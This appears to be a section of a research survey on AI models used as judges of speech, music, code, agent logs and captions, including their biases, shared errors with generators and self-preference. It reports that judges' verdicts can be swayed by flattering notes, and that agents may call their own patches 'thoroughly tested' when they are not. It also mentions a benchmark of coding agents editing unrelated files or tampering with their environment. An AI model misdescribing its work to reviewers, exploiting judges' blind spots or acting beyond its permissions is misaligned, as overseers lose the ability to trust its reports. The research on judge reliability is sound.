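Most of these effects were weak or inconsistent when the same judges scored recordings one at a time. SQ-LLM, a specialised judge, gave the louder copies the same scores as the originals but preferred them at a rate of 0.591 in direct comparisons. UniSRM, another specialised judge, gave at least 84% of recordings the same score after the team added silence at both ends. When it compared a recording directly with a copy that had an extra second of silence at each end, it preferred the padded copy at a rate of only 0.069.

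Coarse scales partly explain why a preference can appear in direct comparisons but not in scores. Suppose a judge's internal estimates for two recordings are 4.1 and 4.3. On a whole-number scale, both get a 4, but in a direct comparison the judge can still pick the second. The same choice repeated over many pairs produces a measurable preference. Scores also vary for unrelated reasons, which can hide a small average change. Gemini's scores for the louder recordings did not increase significantly, although both Gemini models preferred those recordings in pairs.

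Direct comparison is useful for finding a bias, but it can also give an irrelevant difference more influence over the verdict. Allowing ties helps only if the judge uses them, and the models Jeon and colleagues tested rarely did. Presentation order can affect the verdict even more than the property being tested. On the emotion pairs, swapping the order changed Gemini 3.1 Pro's preference by an average of about 0.68 on a scale from 0 to 1. Huo and colleagues averaged the results from both orders to offset this position bias.

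### Reasons that leave out the cause

Five of the six judges also explain their verdicts in writing. Huo and colleagues searched these explanations for words that named the property they had changed. UniSRM's explanations for the loudness pairs never used words such as "loud" or "volume", and fewer than 1% mentioned amplitude, decibels or level. These explanations all used general terms such as "naturalness" or "prosody", which covers the rhythm and melody of speech. At most 3% of the audited explanations for richer wording mentioned length. Judges named repeated speech more often, in about 6% to 28% of explanations, perhaps because repetition is easy to describe.

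In one case, a speaker read "One two three, where is your breakfast" in a neutral voice and a sad voice. SpeechJudge gave the neutral recording 9 out of 10 and the sad one 2. Its explanation called the sad recording flat, slow and robotic. SpeechJudge detected real differences between the recordings but treated them as defects and did not mention that the speaker might be expressing sadness.

Training may contribute to the problem. A model that learns from explanations full of words like "naturalness" and "expressiveness" can produce fluent explanations without identifying what differs in the audio. Song and colleagues point out that developers often keep a training explanation if its final verdict matches the human one, without checking its individual claims about the sound. An explanation that reports a pause where there was none can pass this filter if it favours the right recording.

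Huo and colleagues counted words, so they cannot rule out that a judge detected the loudness and described its effect as "clearer" speech. Either way, a developer reading the explanation would not learn that lowering the volume might change the verdict.

### Music and other sounds

*What Do Audio-Language Judges of Generated Music Listen For?* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) reports a comparable audit for music. It tested five open models on 2,748 generated clips that 14 experts had rated for musical quality and fit to the prompt. The models' quality ratings correlated with the experts' at 0.11 to 0.31 when the models heard the music, and at no more than 0.05 when they received only the instructions and the prompt. A single expert's ratings correlated with the average of the others' at 0.61. The prompt gives little information about musical quality, so relying on it works less well than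 relying on a transcript can for speech.

The researchers then kept the prompt but replaced the clip with one that another generator had made for it. All five judges' ratings of how well the clip matched the prompt followed the clip they heard, but only two judges' quality ratings did. Qwen3-Omni's quality ratings had the highest correlation with the experts', but even it followed the experts more closely on prompt matching than on quality.

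Pairwise verdicts were worse. When shown each pair in both orders, the four smaller judges picked the same position both times for 69% to 99% of pairs. Qwen3-Omni did so for 25%, and its preference, averaged over both orders, agreed with the experts' on 67%. For one judge, Music Flamingo, the correlation between its quality ratings and the experts' ranged from 0.00 to 0.25 across three wordings of the instruction. The audit did not include closed models such as Gemini, which may behave differently.

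Evidence on other sounds, such as footsteps, rain or machinery, is scarcer. *CoTTAGE* (2026), which introduces a judge for audio generated from text, describes early work on audio judges as focused mainly on speech. A speech judge's results are weak evidence of how well a judge can assess these other sounds, since a recording of rain has no transcript for it to use.

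## Tests of code judges against what the code does

Researchers have to test judges of pictures or speech against human opinion. They can also test a judge of code by running the program to see what it does. If a request calls for a function that returns 7 and the function returns 8, a judge that accepted it was wrong, whatever human reviewers thought.

In practice, researchers rely on tests, which run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. Tests are too weak if they leave out the inputs that break the code, and too strict if they require something the request never mentioned, such as the exact wording of an error message. Either fault distorts a judge's measured error rate. Rejecting a faulty patch that weak tests passed counts as a false alarm, and accepting a reasonable patch that a strict test failed counts as a false success.

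### Ninety Django patches

SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark for coding agents, gives an agent a problem that users reported in an open-source project and tests the patch it writes. A later project, SWE-ABS, adds stronger tests derived from the official fix. For Django, a Python web framework, 16.7% of the patches that pass the original tests fail the stronger ones. The benchmark counts these patches as solving the problem, but a reviewer is supposed to reject patches like them.

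In November 2026 Shen and colleagues tested whether Claude models reject incorrect patches. They selected 90 Django patches written by agents, of which 55 counted as wrong and 35 as correct after the relabelling described earlier. Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 each reviewed every patch at low, medium and high effort, a setting that controls how much work a model does before it answers. The reviewer received the issue text and the whole repository with the patch applied. It could read files, run commands and write its own tests, but it had no access to the internet, the official fix or the scoring tests. Shen and colleagues instructed it to reject a patch only for an unmet requirement or a functional defect that matters.

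| Model | Effort | Wrong patches accepted (of 55) | Correct patches rejected (of 35) | Mean cost per review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 5.5 | Low | 37 (67%) | 2 | 4.4 cents |
| Opus 5.5 | Medium | 26 (47%) | 2 | 9.5 cents |
| Opus 5.5 | High | 25 (45%) | 2 | 12.0 cents |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Low | 36 (65%) | 2 | 2.3 cents |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Medium | 33 (60%) | 3 | 2.7 cents |
| Sonnet 5.5 | High | 27 (49%) | 3 | 4.7 cents |
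| Haiku 5.5 | Low | 43 (78%) | 2 | 0.2 cents |
| Haiku 5.5 | Medium | 35 (64%) | 7 | 0.4 cents |
| Haiku 5.5 | High | 28 (51%) | 4 | 0.8 cents |

The Opus results are the most reliable, because the researchers registered their hypotheses and analysis for that model in advance. At high effort, Opus caught 13 wrong patches that it had accepted at low effort, and missed one that it had caught at low effort. Its verdicts at medium and high effort differed on only three wrong patches. The absolute rates are less certain, because the test included only 55 wrong patches. Opus's true rate of false success at high effort could be anywhere from about 33% to 58%.

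Opus produced no reasoning before its verdict in 18 of its 90 low-effort reviews, and it accepted the patch in all 18. Twelve of those patches were correct, so part of its good record on correct patches may come from accepting by default.

Opus at medium effort rejected 29 of the 55 wrong patches, only two more than Haiku at high effort, and cost about 12 times as much per review. Both models rejected 22 of the same patches. Blocking every patch that either model rejected would have stopped 34 of the 55.

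Suppose a project receives 1,000 patches, of which 833 are correct and 167 (16.7%) are wrong. Opus at medium effort accepts 33 of every 35 correct patches and 26 of every 55 wrong ones, so it would accept about 785 correct patches and 79 wrong ones. About 90.9% of the accepted patches would be correct, compared with 83.3% without review. The reviewer would reject about half of the wrong patches, but about one in 11 of the patches it accepted would still be wrong.

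It has also rejected 136 patches, of which about 48, or roughly a third, were correct. The estimate of 48 is uncertain because it is based on only two false alarms in 35 patches. The true false-alarm rate could plausibly be between about 2% and 19%, which would put the number of correct patches rejected between 13 and 155. The share of accepted patches that are correct barely depends on this rate, and would still be about 90% if the rate were 19%.

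### What the failing tests require

The finding that Opus misses nearly half of the wrong patches holds only if those patches fail to do what the person who reported the issue wanted. The stronger tests come from the official fix, which can do more than the issue asked for. After the reviews, Shen and colleagues had another instance of Opus 5.5 judge, for each wrong patch, whether the issue requires the behaviour that the failing test checks. It answered yes for 6 patches, no for 32 and unclear for 14. The other three had no failing test because the researchers had found their defects by reading the code.

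At high effort, Opus accepted one of the six patches that had a clearly required behaviour and 17 of the 32 that did not. With those 32 left out, it accepted 13 of the remaining 23 patches at low effort and 8 at high effort. It still did better at high effort, but with so few patches the difference could be chance.

If all 32 are instead acceptable patches and are counted as correct, Opus at high effort would have accepted 8 of 23 wrong patches (35%) and rejected 17 of 67 correct ones (25%). At low effort it would have accepted 57% of the wrong patches and rejected 15% of the correct ones. Opus would then look rather strict instead of lenient, and extra effort would have reduced false successes but increased false alarms.

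That reading is extreme, because no person checked the coding, the coder was the model under test, and users often want more than they write in an issue. A user who reports that a date field crashes on one input probably wants it to work on similar inputs too. A person who knows the project could settle many of these cases in advance by writing down what a patch must do.

The reviewers' comments suggest that some false successes came from how the models judged a defect's importance. Across the nine settings, the models accepted a wrong patch 290 times. In 111 of these reviews, the written feedback described the defect that made the patch wrong. A system that merges patches on the verdict alone would have let these defects through, even though a developer could have learned about them from the feedback. Two models classified the comments, again without a human check.

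Most of the false alarms also cited real defects. Of the 27 rejections of correct patches, 18 cited a defect that the official fix shares, and five cited a defect outside the scope of the issue. Only one cited a defect that does not occur.

### Fixes the reviewer remembers

The Django issues date from before 2024, and the official fixes are public, so a model may have seen them in training. Shen and colleagues tested for this by giving Opus only the text of each issue and asking it to write the official fix. They counted only changed lines that do not appear in the issue, since Opus would be unlikely to reproduce them exactly without having seen the fix. Opus reproduced 67% of those lines overall, and all of them for 38 of 67 issues.

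Opus accepted wrong patches more often for issues whose fix it had fully reproduced than for those whose fix it had reproduced only in part, although knowing the right answer should make a wrong one easier to spot. The rates were 64% and 27% at medium effort, and 57% and 31% at high effort. The researchers suggest that the model may compare a patch with the fix it remembers and accept one that resembles it, without checking the patch against the issue and the code.

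The pattern could also arise because wrong patches for well-known issues are harder to tell from correct ones. The groups are small (28 and 26 patches), and nine issues changed groups when the team repeated the memory test. The 47% may be too high or too low for a company's private code, where there is no public fix to remember.

### Correct code that judges reject

Jin and Chen (2026) reported the opposite fault in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* They gave five models short Python programs from three public benchmarks, each in a correct and a buggy version, and asked whether the program met its written requirement. The models could not run any code. In one prompt, Jin and Chen asked only for yes or no. In another they also asked for an explanation, and in the fullest they asked for an explanation and a corrected program whenever the answer was no.

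In one benchmark, GPT-4o rejected 26% of the correct programs when it gave only a verdict, and 73% when it also had to explain its verdict and fix the code. Averaged over all models and benchmarks, the share of correct programs rejected rose from 41.9% to 60.7%, while the share of buggy programs accepted fell from 11.5% to 7.9%. In nearly half of the explanations for rejecting correct code, the model claimed the logic was faulty, often without giving an input on which the program would fail. In another 14%, it invented a requirement.

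One plausible explanation for these results is that asking a model for a fix implies that the code is broken, even though asking it to justify itself is supposed to make it more careful. However, *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026), a replication with six newer models, found that the released benchmark labels were less reliable than they appeared.

The code meant to verify the largest benchmark's programs defined its tests but never called them, so any program that loaded passed. The benchmark's 533 pairs also reused just 91 programs labeled correct, so one wrong label could count against a model half a dozen times. Some of those labels were wrong. One task asks for the smallest number whose factorial is divisible by the input. For an input of 7, the reference program returns 6, but 6! is 720, which is not divisible by 7.

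Farrag scored the new models first against the original labels, then against labels checked with stronger tests, and finally against labels corrected by running disputed programs on inputs the requirement allows. The last two rows of the table also include Java programs.

| Models and labels | False alarms, verdict only | False alarms, explanation and fix | Increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Five original models, original labels | 41.9% | 60.7% | 18.8 points |
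| Six newer models, original labels | 14.9% | 20.3% | 5.4 points |
| Six newer models, labels checked by tests | 10.6% | 16.0% | 5.4 points |
| Six newer models, corrected labels | 3.7% | 5.9% | 2.2 points |

The change of models and settings accounts for the large drop between the first two rows. The corrections in the last row remove about two thirds of the remaining false alarms, which is nearly as large a drop in relative terms. Much of the apparent over-rejection was judges rejecting code that was in fact defective. In one round of checking, 39 more "correct" programs turned out to be faulty, and a model had already identified the fault in 29 of them. The corrected rates may be too low, though, because Farrag looked for defects mainly in programs that a model had rejected. Faulty programs that every model accepted are probably still counted as "correct".

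Despite all of this, asking for an explanation and a fix still multiplied false alarms by about 1.4 to 1.6 in every row. How much that matters depends on the starting rate. With the corrected labels and 10 buggy programs in every 100, the fuller prompt adds about two false alarms per 100 programs, and both prompts catch nearly all of the buggy ones. The fuller prompt also gives developers a proposed fix. These fixes passed the task's tests in 93.1% of correct rejections, but they can break working code when the rejection is mistaken. Of 121 fixes to programs that still counted as correct, 35 failed the tests or did not run.

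The stronger models in the replication also rejected fewer correct programs. Under the fuller prompt, Claude Opus 5.5, which Farrag tested separately, rejected 3.8% of correct programs, compared with 18.6% for Haiku 5.5. Both rates use the labels checked by tests.

These models accepted about 1% of the buggy programs, while Claude reviewers accepted at least 45% of the wrong Django patches. Most of that gap probably comes from differences in the code. The buggy programs are short functions, typically with one clear mistake, that a judge can trace step by step. The wrong Django patches had already passed the original tests, and their defects may depend on code in other files. A low error rate on short functions is therefore a poor predictor of how well a judge will do on patches to a large project.

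### Notes about unchanged code

A judge that is unsure about code may rely on how the code is described. In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) gave judges pairs of answers to programming problems, one correct and one incorrect. They added a short note about each answer to the prompt without changing the code. For example, the notes might describe the first answer as a refined revision and the second as the original draft, or say that 90% of developers preferred the style of the first. They tested eleven kinds of note, as well as the order of the answers.

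The table shows results for Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a small open model, on problems whose answers are complete programs. Each note describes the first answer, so it favours the correct program in one column and the incorrect program in the next.

| Note about the first answer | Accuracy, correct answer first | Accuracy, correct answer second | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 61.0% | 44.3% | 52.6% |
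| Confident tone | 92.6% | 8.4% | 50.5% |
| Refined revision | 86.9% | 16.8% | 51.9% |
| Extended, highly detailed | 30.4% | 72.1% | 51.2% |

On average, this judge performed close to chance even without a note. When a note was added, it determined most of the verdicts. The judge favored answers less when they were described as long and detailed, although earlier work on text judges found that they preferred longer answers.

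Qwen3-4B, a better judge, shifted less. With the "refined revision" note, its accuracy rose from 67.5% to 76.7% when the note favoured the correct answer and fell from 75.4% to 65.5% when it favoured the incorrect one. Its average barely changed, from 71.5% without a note to 71.1% with it. The note shifted which answer the model preferred without making it better or worse at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. These figures may describe only part of the data, because the general-purpose Qwen judge gave a usable verdict on only about 44% of inputs.

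Zhao and colleagues also tested an unspecified version of GPT, but only with the correct answer first. The "refined revision" note raised its accuracy from 96.9% to 97.5% on easy problems and from 60.2% to 75.0% on hard ones. Because they didn't test the reverse order, we can't tell how much accuracy would fall if the note described the wrong answer. Some notes lowered accuracy. When the judge had to pick the correct test for a program, a note saying that the correct answer came from a well-known model lowered its accuracy from 77.5% to 62.5%.

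This matters in practice because agents write such notes themselves. A pull request usually comes with a description, and an agent can call its patch refined or thoroughly tested even if it isn't. Shen and colleagues withheld the agents' messages from their Claude reviewers, so their results don't show whether a confident description would have changed the verdicts. None of the judges in the experiments with notes is known to be a current frontier model, and a reviewer that can run the code has better evidence than the tone of the description.

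### Approving code that cannot run

*Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (Fetanat, 2026) describes a case where a judge's scores did not collapse when a generator started producing Python programs with invalid syntax in bulk. Such programs cannot run, so one would expect even a weak judge to reject them.

The study repeated an earlier evaluation that tested a small open model, Qwen-2.5-7B, and two further-trained versions of it on 421 coding problems. One version was trained using execution tests and the other using a model judge's scores. In the first run, about 0.4% of each model's answers were invalid Python. In the repeat, the base model's rate was still 0.4%, but the further-trained versions' rates rose to 63% and 67%. Nearly all the invalid answers from the version trained using the judge's scores had mismatched brackets, such as a loop header with an extra closing parenthesis.

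The judge, the larger Qwen-2.5-72B, read the code without running it. Its headline score for the version with 67% invalid answers fell from 96.7% to 94.0%.

The score stayed high for two reasons. First, the judge approved 61% of the invalid answers, compared with 83% of the valid ones. It may have followed the intended logic and overlooked the stray bracket, as a human reader easily could. Second, the score was Pass@32, which estimates the chance that at least one of 32 attempts at a problem succeeds. If a judge approved each attempt independently with a probability of only 10%, the score would still be 1 − 0.9^32, or 97%. A single-attempt score shows more of the damage, but the judge still put the damaged model only 16 points below the original, although the share of valid answers differed by 66.5 points.

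Fetanat then damaged between 10% and 60% of the original model's answers by adding an extra bracket to each. This changed the judge's Pass@32 by at most 0.24 points.

A syntax check remedies this with almost no computation, because Python's own parser can do it without running the program. Counting only approved answers that also parse lowered the damaged model's single-attempt score by 40.5 points and the original model's by 0.2. Developers who use a judge for code have little reason to skip this check.

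It is still unknown what damaged the answers. No one recorded the original model files or server settings. Both trained versions broke in the same way, including the one trained without a judge, so the cause may have been a fault in loading the files. This was a single incident with an old judge, and a current model might well catch the brackets.

With 128 attempts per problem, the damaged model scored 28% on execution tests and 96% with the judge, but that gap exaggerates the judge's leniency. In one of the two benchmarks, the prompt does not state the function name that the tests call, so a correct program that uses another name fails. When Fetanat supplied the names in a separate run, the original model's execution score on that benchmark rose from 12% to 79%.

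### Long changes and long logs

The code discussed so far addresses one problem at a time. Agents also make changes across many files and leave long logs of the commands they ran and the files they edited. A judge of such work has to track how early steps affect later ones.

Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested three model judges on logs from *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, a benchmark for actions that coding agents take without permission, such as editing unrelated files. Three people labelled 200 logs, and the researchers compared each judge's verdicts with the majority label. The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, agreed with the majority on 96.5% of logs about whether the agent had read the right files, on about 93% about whether it had tampered with its environment or wasted resources, and on 72% about whether it had done what the task asked.

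Correcting for chance changes that comparison a lot. Tampering and waste were rare, and Gemini's kappa was about zero on both. Its kappa was 0.85 on reading the right files, which is very good, and 0.37 on following the task. The other two judges agreed with people on about 70% of logs about whether the agent had followed the task, but their kappas were slightly below zero, so their agreement was no better than chance.

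Do and colleagues report that disagreements were concentrated in runs with exceptionally long logs, and suggest that judges lose track of what has accumulated. Length may not be the whole cause, because agents that struggle also produce long logs, and their retries and half-finished repairs would make a run hard to judge at any length. Separating the effects of length and difficulty would require equally difficult logs of different lengths, such as the same run with and without harmless extra steps.

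Access to the repository should help with long changes, but the Django experiment does not measure this, because the reviewer always had access. A model with access also may not use it well. In Do and colleagues' tests, which had agents complete a function rather than review code, the agents missed files they needed or read files they didn't need in 22% to 33% of cases.

A judge that can run code can also fail to run the program it is reviewing. Farrag had a coding agent based on GPT-6.2 Astra review 300 short programs and allowed it to run Python. It ran commands in 171 reviews. In 168 of those, it ran only its own corrected version of the program, which tests the correction but not the complaint about the original. It caught every buggy program and rejected 18% of the correct ones.

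In the same study, including the results of running the requirement's own examples in the prompt had little effect. False alarms fell by 1.5 points, or by 0.4 points with the corrected labels. Such examples rarely cover the unusual input on which judge and label disagree. Farrag cites an experiment by Guo and colleagues in which official test results helped more. With them, five of six reviewers rejected fewer acceptable patches, and two judged every patch correctly. But official test results come close to supplying the answer, and a reviewer of new code rarely has anything as complete.

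None of these experiments tested judges on a change that spans dozens of files, and their error rates do not apply directly to one. Suppose a large, correct change consists of 20 parts, each as easy to misjudge as a Django patch. If Opus had a 2 in 35 chance of wrongly objecting to each part, independently of the others, it would raise at least one mistaken objection to about 69% of such changes. A single accept-or-reject verdict would be of little use, and a developer would need a separate finding for each part. Separate findings would still miss defects that arise between parts, such as two files that each rely on the other to check a user's permissions.

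## Measurements of errors that judge and generator share

A judge helps only when it catches the generator's errors, and its average accuracy is a poor guide to how often it does. If the judge and generator go wrong on the same cases, the judge fails mainly on the errors it is needed to catch.

Suppose the generator gets a share *p* of requests wrong and the judge gives the wrong verdict on a share *q*. Let *r* be the correlation between the two errors, which is 0 if they are unrelated. Both are then wrong on this share of cases:

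P(both wrong) = pq + r × √(p(1 − p) × q(1 − q))

Here *pq* is the overlap expected by chance, and the rest comes from correlated errors. If the generator and the judge are each wrong on 20% of requests (*p* = *q* = 0.2), both would be wrong on 4% of requests by chance. A correlation of 0.25 adds 0.25 × 0.16, or another 4 percentage points, which makes 8%. The judge then misses 40% of the generator's errors, compared with 20% if their errors were independent.

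| Correlation | Both wrong | Wrong outputs the judge accepts | Right outputs the judge rejects | Share of accepted outputs that are wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 4% | 20% | 20% | 5.9% |
| 0.25 | 8% | 40% | 15% | 10.5% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 60% | 10% | 14.3% |
| 1 | 20% | 100% | 0% | 20% |

The judge is 80% accurate in every row, including the last, where it accepts everything.

*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) concludes that researchers must test a judge on the generator's own errors, since a judge can do well on artificial errors or errors from other sources and still miss the ones this generator tends to make. Planted defects show whether a judge can detect a kind of error, but not how strongly the judge's errors correlate with the generator's. That correlation may also change as generators improve. In *Variation in Verification* (2025), judges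 had more trouble rejecting wrong answers from stronger generators, because those answers contained fewer obvious slips such as self-contradictions.

### Which models make the same mistakes

Accurate models agree on most questions even if their errors are unrelated, so raw agreement is a poor measure of shared error. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) corrected for this with a measure built like Cohen's kappa that bases chance agreement on the two models' accuracies. It counts different wrong options as disagreement and uses the probability each model assigns to every option, not just its top choice.

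Goel and colleagues then had nine language models mark free-text answers from 39 models, without access to the correct answers. They measured the similarity between models separately, using multiple-choice versions of the same questions. Every judge gave higher marks to models more similar to itself, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this is legitimate, because accurate models resemble accurate judges, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Llama had done better on the multiple-choice version, with 51% against 41%.

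They also compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions explained little of this trend.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On Stanford's Helm leaderboard, the 71 models gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they picked wrong answers at random. On a leaderboard from the company Hugging Face, which had 349 models and more options per question, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected at random.

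A shared developer was associated with 6.6 points more agreement on errors on the Hugging Face questions and 2.2 points more on Helm. A shared base architecture, which the researchers could identify only for the Hugging Face models, added 7.6 points. Accuracy mattered more on Helm. According to the published regression, two models each one standard deviation more accurate than average agree on their errors about 13.5 points more often than two average models. Wrong answer keys could explain some of this, because two accurate models that both answer a mislabelled question correctly would count as sharing a mistake.

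Models from different companies can give the same wrong answers. When a model from Google and one from the company Writer both got a Helm question wrong, they gave the same answer 99.9% of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two models.

The researchers also used one model's answers as the answer key for grading the other models, which is a simple form of judging. This overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the judge, because a wrong answer counted as right whenever the judge had made the same mistake. The overstatement tended to be larger for models from the judge's own developer. The method understated the accuracy of models stronger than the judge.

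*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) seems to contradict these results. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 checked agents' work against written criteria, and their errors overlapped by only 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks. However, errors can be correlated even when their overlap is low. If "overlap" means the number of errors both judges made divided by the number at least one of them made, two judges with error rates of 20% would overlap by 11% if their errors were independent and by 25% if their errors had a correlation of 0.25.

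### Judges from another family

Some developers, including OpenAI, have one model both write and review code, so it matters whether a judge from another model family would catch more errors. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models on nine sets of text problems, from sudoku to mathematics. They measured a judge's benefit as the share of accepted answers that are right minus the share of answers that were right without a judge. In the table above, this benefit is 14.1 percentage points when the judge's errors are unrelated to the generator's, and 9.5 points when the errors have a correlation of 0.25.

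Models gained least when they checked their own answers, somewhat more when a model from the same family checked them, and most when a model from another family did. Models that were better at solving the problems accepted more of the wrong answers from themselves and their own family, but slightly fewer of the wrong answers from other families.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, found much less benefit from mixing families. They had 15 open models from five families judge fixed statements, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two", and counted how often two models accepted the same false one. They obtained the verdicts from linear probes, simple classifiers that predict from a model's internal activations whether a statement is true. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26,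 but joint acceptance of false statements fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, joint acceptance rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

The change is so small because about half of the joint errors came from the formula's pq term, which depends only on the error rates. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a developer would learn far more by testing a particular pair than by checking that the two models come from different companies.

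The two studies differ in what the models judged. In Lu and colleagues' study, judges read a model's reasoning and answer, and a model that has just used a line of reasoning may well accept it again. Gorbett and colleagues had models judge statements that none of them had generated, and note that errors may correlate more when one model judges another's output.

### What researchers can certify without labels

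Measuring *p*, *q* and *r* requires correct labels, which people rarely have for new outputs. Gorbett and colleagues partly avoid this need by pairing each statement with its opposite, so that exactly one of the two is true. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them, so two models that both do this share an error, whichever statement is false. The shared error rate must be at least as high as the rate at which this happens.

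Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false statement in ten. In six of these, both models also accept the true statement, and the contradiction exposes the error. In the other four, they reject the true statement, so their verdicts are consistent and look the same as two models agreeing on the truth.

In written answers on three of the datasets, 8% to 37% of the statements that a typical pair of models both accepted were false, and the method could certify without labels that 2% to 11% were false. The guarantee fails if the two statements being compared can both be true. For an image judge, "the door is open" and "the door is not open" would work, but "a cup is left of the plate" and "a cup is right of the plate" would not, because a picture can show a cup on each side.

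Gorbett and colleagues also tested whether probes share fewer errors than written answers. With thresholds set so that both methods accepted the same share of statements, joint acceptance of false statements fell from 13.3% with written answers to 9.1% with probes. Nearly all of the improvement came from greater accuracy. The joint rate expected if errors were independent (pq) fell from 9.3% to 5.4%, while the part due to correlated errors fell only from 4.0% to 3.7%. Some of the gain may also come from the labelled examples used to train the probes, since the written answers used none. Users of closed models can't run such probes.

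The probes do help people decide which statements to recheck. The researchers ranked the statements that both probes accepted, putting those where at least one probe was close to undecided at the top. About 23% of the top tenth were false, compared with 10% of them all.

All of this evidence on shared error, from Goel and colleagues to Gorbett and colleagues, comes from text, mostly multiple-choice questions or short statements. It is good evidence that language models share mistakes, but it doesn't measure how often an image judge misses the defects that an image generator produces.

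### Judges that favour their own captions

In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (Koyama, Wada and colleagues, 2026), twelve vision-language models each captioned 4,500 photos. Each model then scored all 54,000 captions twice, once with human-written captions for reference and once without.

A model might give its own captions high scores because it is lenient or because the captions are good. The researchers corrected for leniency by rescaling each judge's average scores to the same mean and spread. They then corrected for quality by rescaling the scores that each caption writer received from the 12 judges. The result measures how much higher a judge scores its own captions than the other judges do, in standard deviations.

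All 12 models favoured their own captions, with or without the references. InternVL2.5-8B had the highest bias score, 3.02 with references, which is close to the maximum possible with 12 judges. GPT-4o had one of the lower scores, at 0.55 with references and 1.08 without. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored even lower with references, at 0.49, but mostly because LLaVA-1.5 gave Qwen's captions exceptionally low scores, which stretched the scale. Without LLaVA-1.5, Qwen's score was 0.93. References did not reliably reduce the bias, and Gemini 2.5 Pro favoured its own captions more with them (2.64) than without (1.84).

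The rescaled scores measure how unusual a judge's ratings are, not how many points the judge adds. If the other 11 judges nearly agree, even a tiny difference from them produces a high rescaled score. The scores also compare judges with one another, not with people, so a judge that was the only one to rate a good caption highly would appear just as biased as one that overrated a bad caption.

In one example, though, Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly misjudged its own caption, which described some wood as beehives and mentioned a beekeeper who isn't in the photo. Most judges scored the caption below their own averages, but Gemini gave it the full 1.000, above its average of 0.761 for its own captions.

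Some models also favoured related models. Of the 12 scores that four Qwen-based models gave one another, nine were above average. LLaVA-1.5 favoured two later LLaVA models, with scores of 1.40 and 1.30. One of the two reuses LLaVA-1.5's connector, the component that passes image features to the language model, and some of its training data. Koyama and colleagues suggest that such reuse causes the preference, but they didn't test this. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2, which come from different companies, also favoured each other strongly.

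Combining five judges' scores nearly eliminated self-preference, and the combined scores agreed with people about as well as GPT-4o's did. Combining scores removes favouritism when the judges favour different models, but it can't correct a mistake that all five make.

Self-preference can greatly affect a ranking. In *EduIllustrate* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 scored illustrated lessons, including their own. Gemini scored its own lessons 9.2 points higher than GPT-5 did, and GPT-5 scored its own 20.6 points higher than Gemini did. GPT-5 ranked its own lessons first, but Gemini ranked them last. *EduIllustrate* concludes that Gemini's self-preference is smaller, but these two gaps alone can't establish that, because GPT-5 may be more lenient in general. If its scores were 5.7 points higher than Gemini's apart from any self-preference, each model would be favouring its own lessons by 14.9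 points.

### Shared taste and shared blindness

Gemini may have scored the beekeeper caption highly because its scoring favors that wording, or because it mistook the wood for beehives both when writing the caption and when judging it. Rewriting all outputs in a neutral style would remove the preference for wording but would not correct the misreading.

Evidence on whether judges simply prefer their own output is mixed, and again comes mostly from text. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), each of eight judges of medical answers ranked its own answer higher than the other judges did, by an average of 1.22 places out of eight. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) used pairs of equal quality and found that eight of 20 judges favoured their own text, nine disfavoured it and three were close to neutral. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) found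 no detectable preference among judges for their own text. It also cites work in which, on questions with checkable answers, strong judges preferred their own answers mostly because those answers were right.

In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether judges miss the same errors they make as generators. Six open vision-language models answered questions about medical images, and each then judged the wrong answers of all six without knowing which model had written them. After adjustment for how lenient each judge was and how easy each error was to accept, every model was more likely to accept its own wrong answers than those of other models, with odds 2.3 to 8.5 times as high. A judge that accepts half of the other models' errors would therefore accept about 70% to 90% of its own.

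The researchers also had the models answer again without seeing their earlier wrong answers. In 79% of cases, a model gave the same wrong answer or a compatible one. A preference for its own wording can't explain this, because the model couldn't see that wording. The 79% figure overstates how specific the errors are, since medical image datasets include many yes-or-no questions, where a second wrong answer must match the first. The models were also small and judged little better than chance, with 48.5% of verdicts wrong on average, so these rates probably don't apply to the strongest current models.

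Two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question always match, so tasks with many possible answers give better evidence of shared errors. In *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026), models followed paths through an image and reported a sequence of eight colours. When two runs of the same model both failed on an image, they gave the same wrong sequence 42% to 74% of the time, depending on the model. Asking the same judge again is therefore a weak check on its first answer.

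Models with different image encoders can also overlook changes to the same images. In *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, Zhang (2026) blurred the part of each image that the question was about and measured how much the model's output changed. Six models tended to ignore the blur on the same images, with an average correlation of 0.40 between models (0.51 within a family and 0.37 across families). A model can ignore the image and still answer correctly, so these correlations don't measure shared error.

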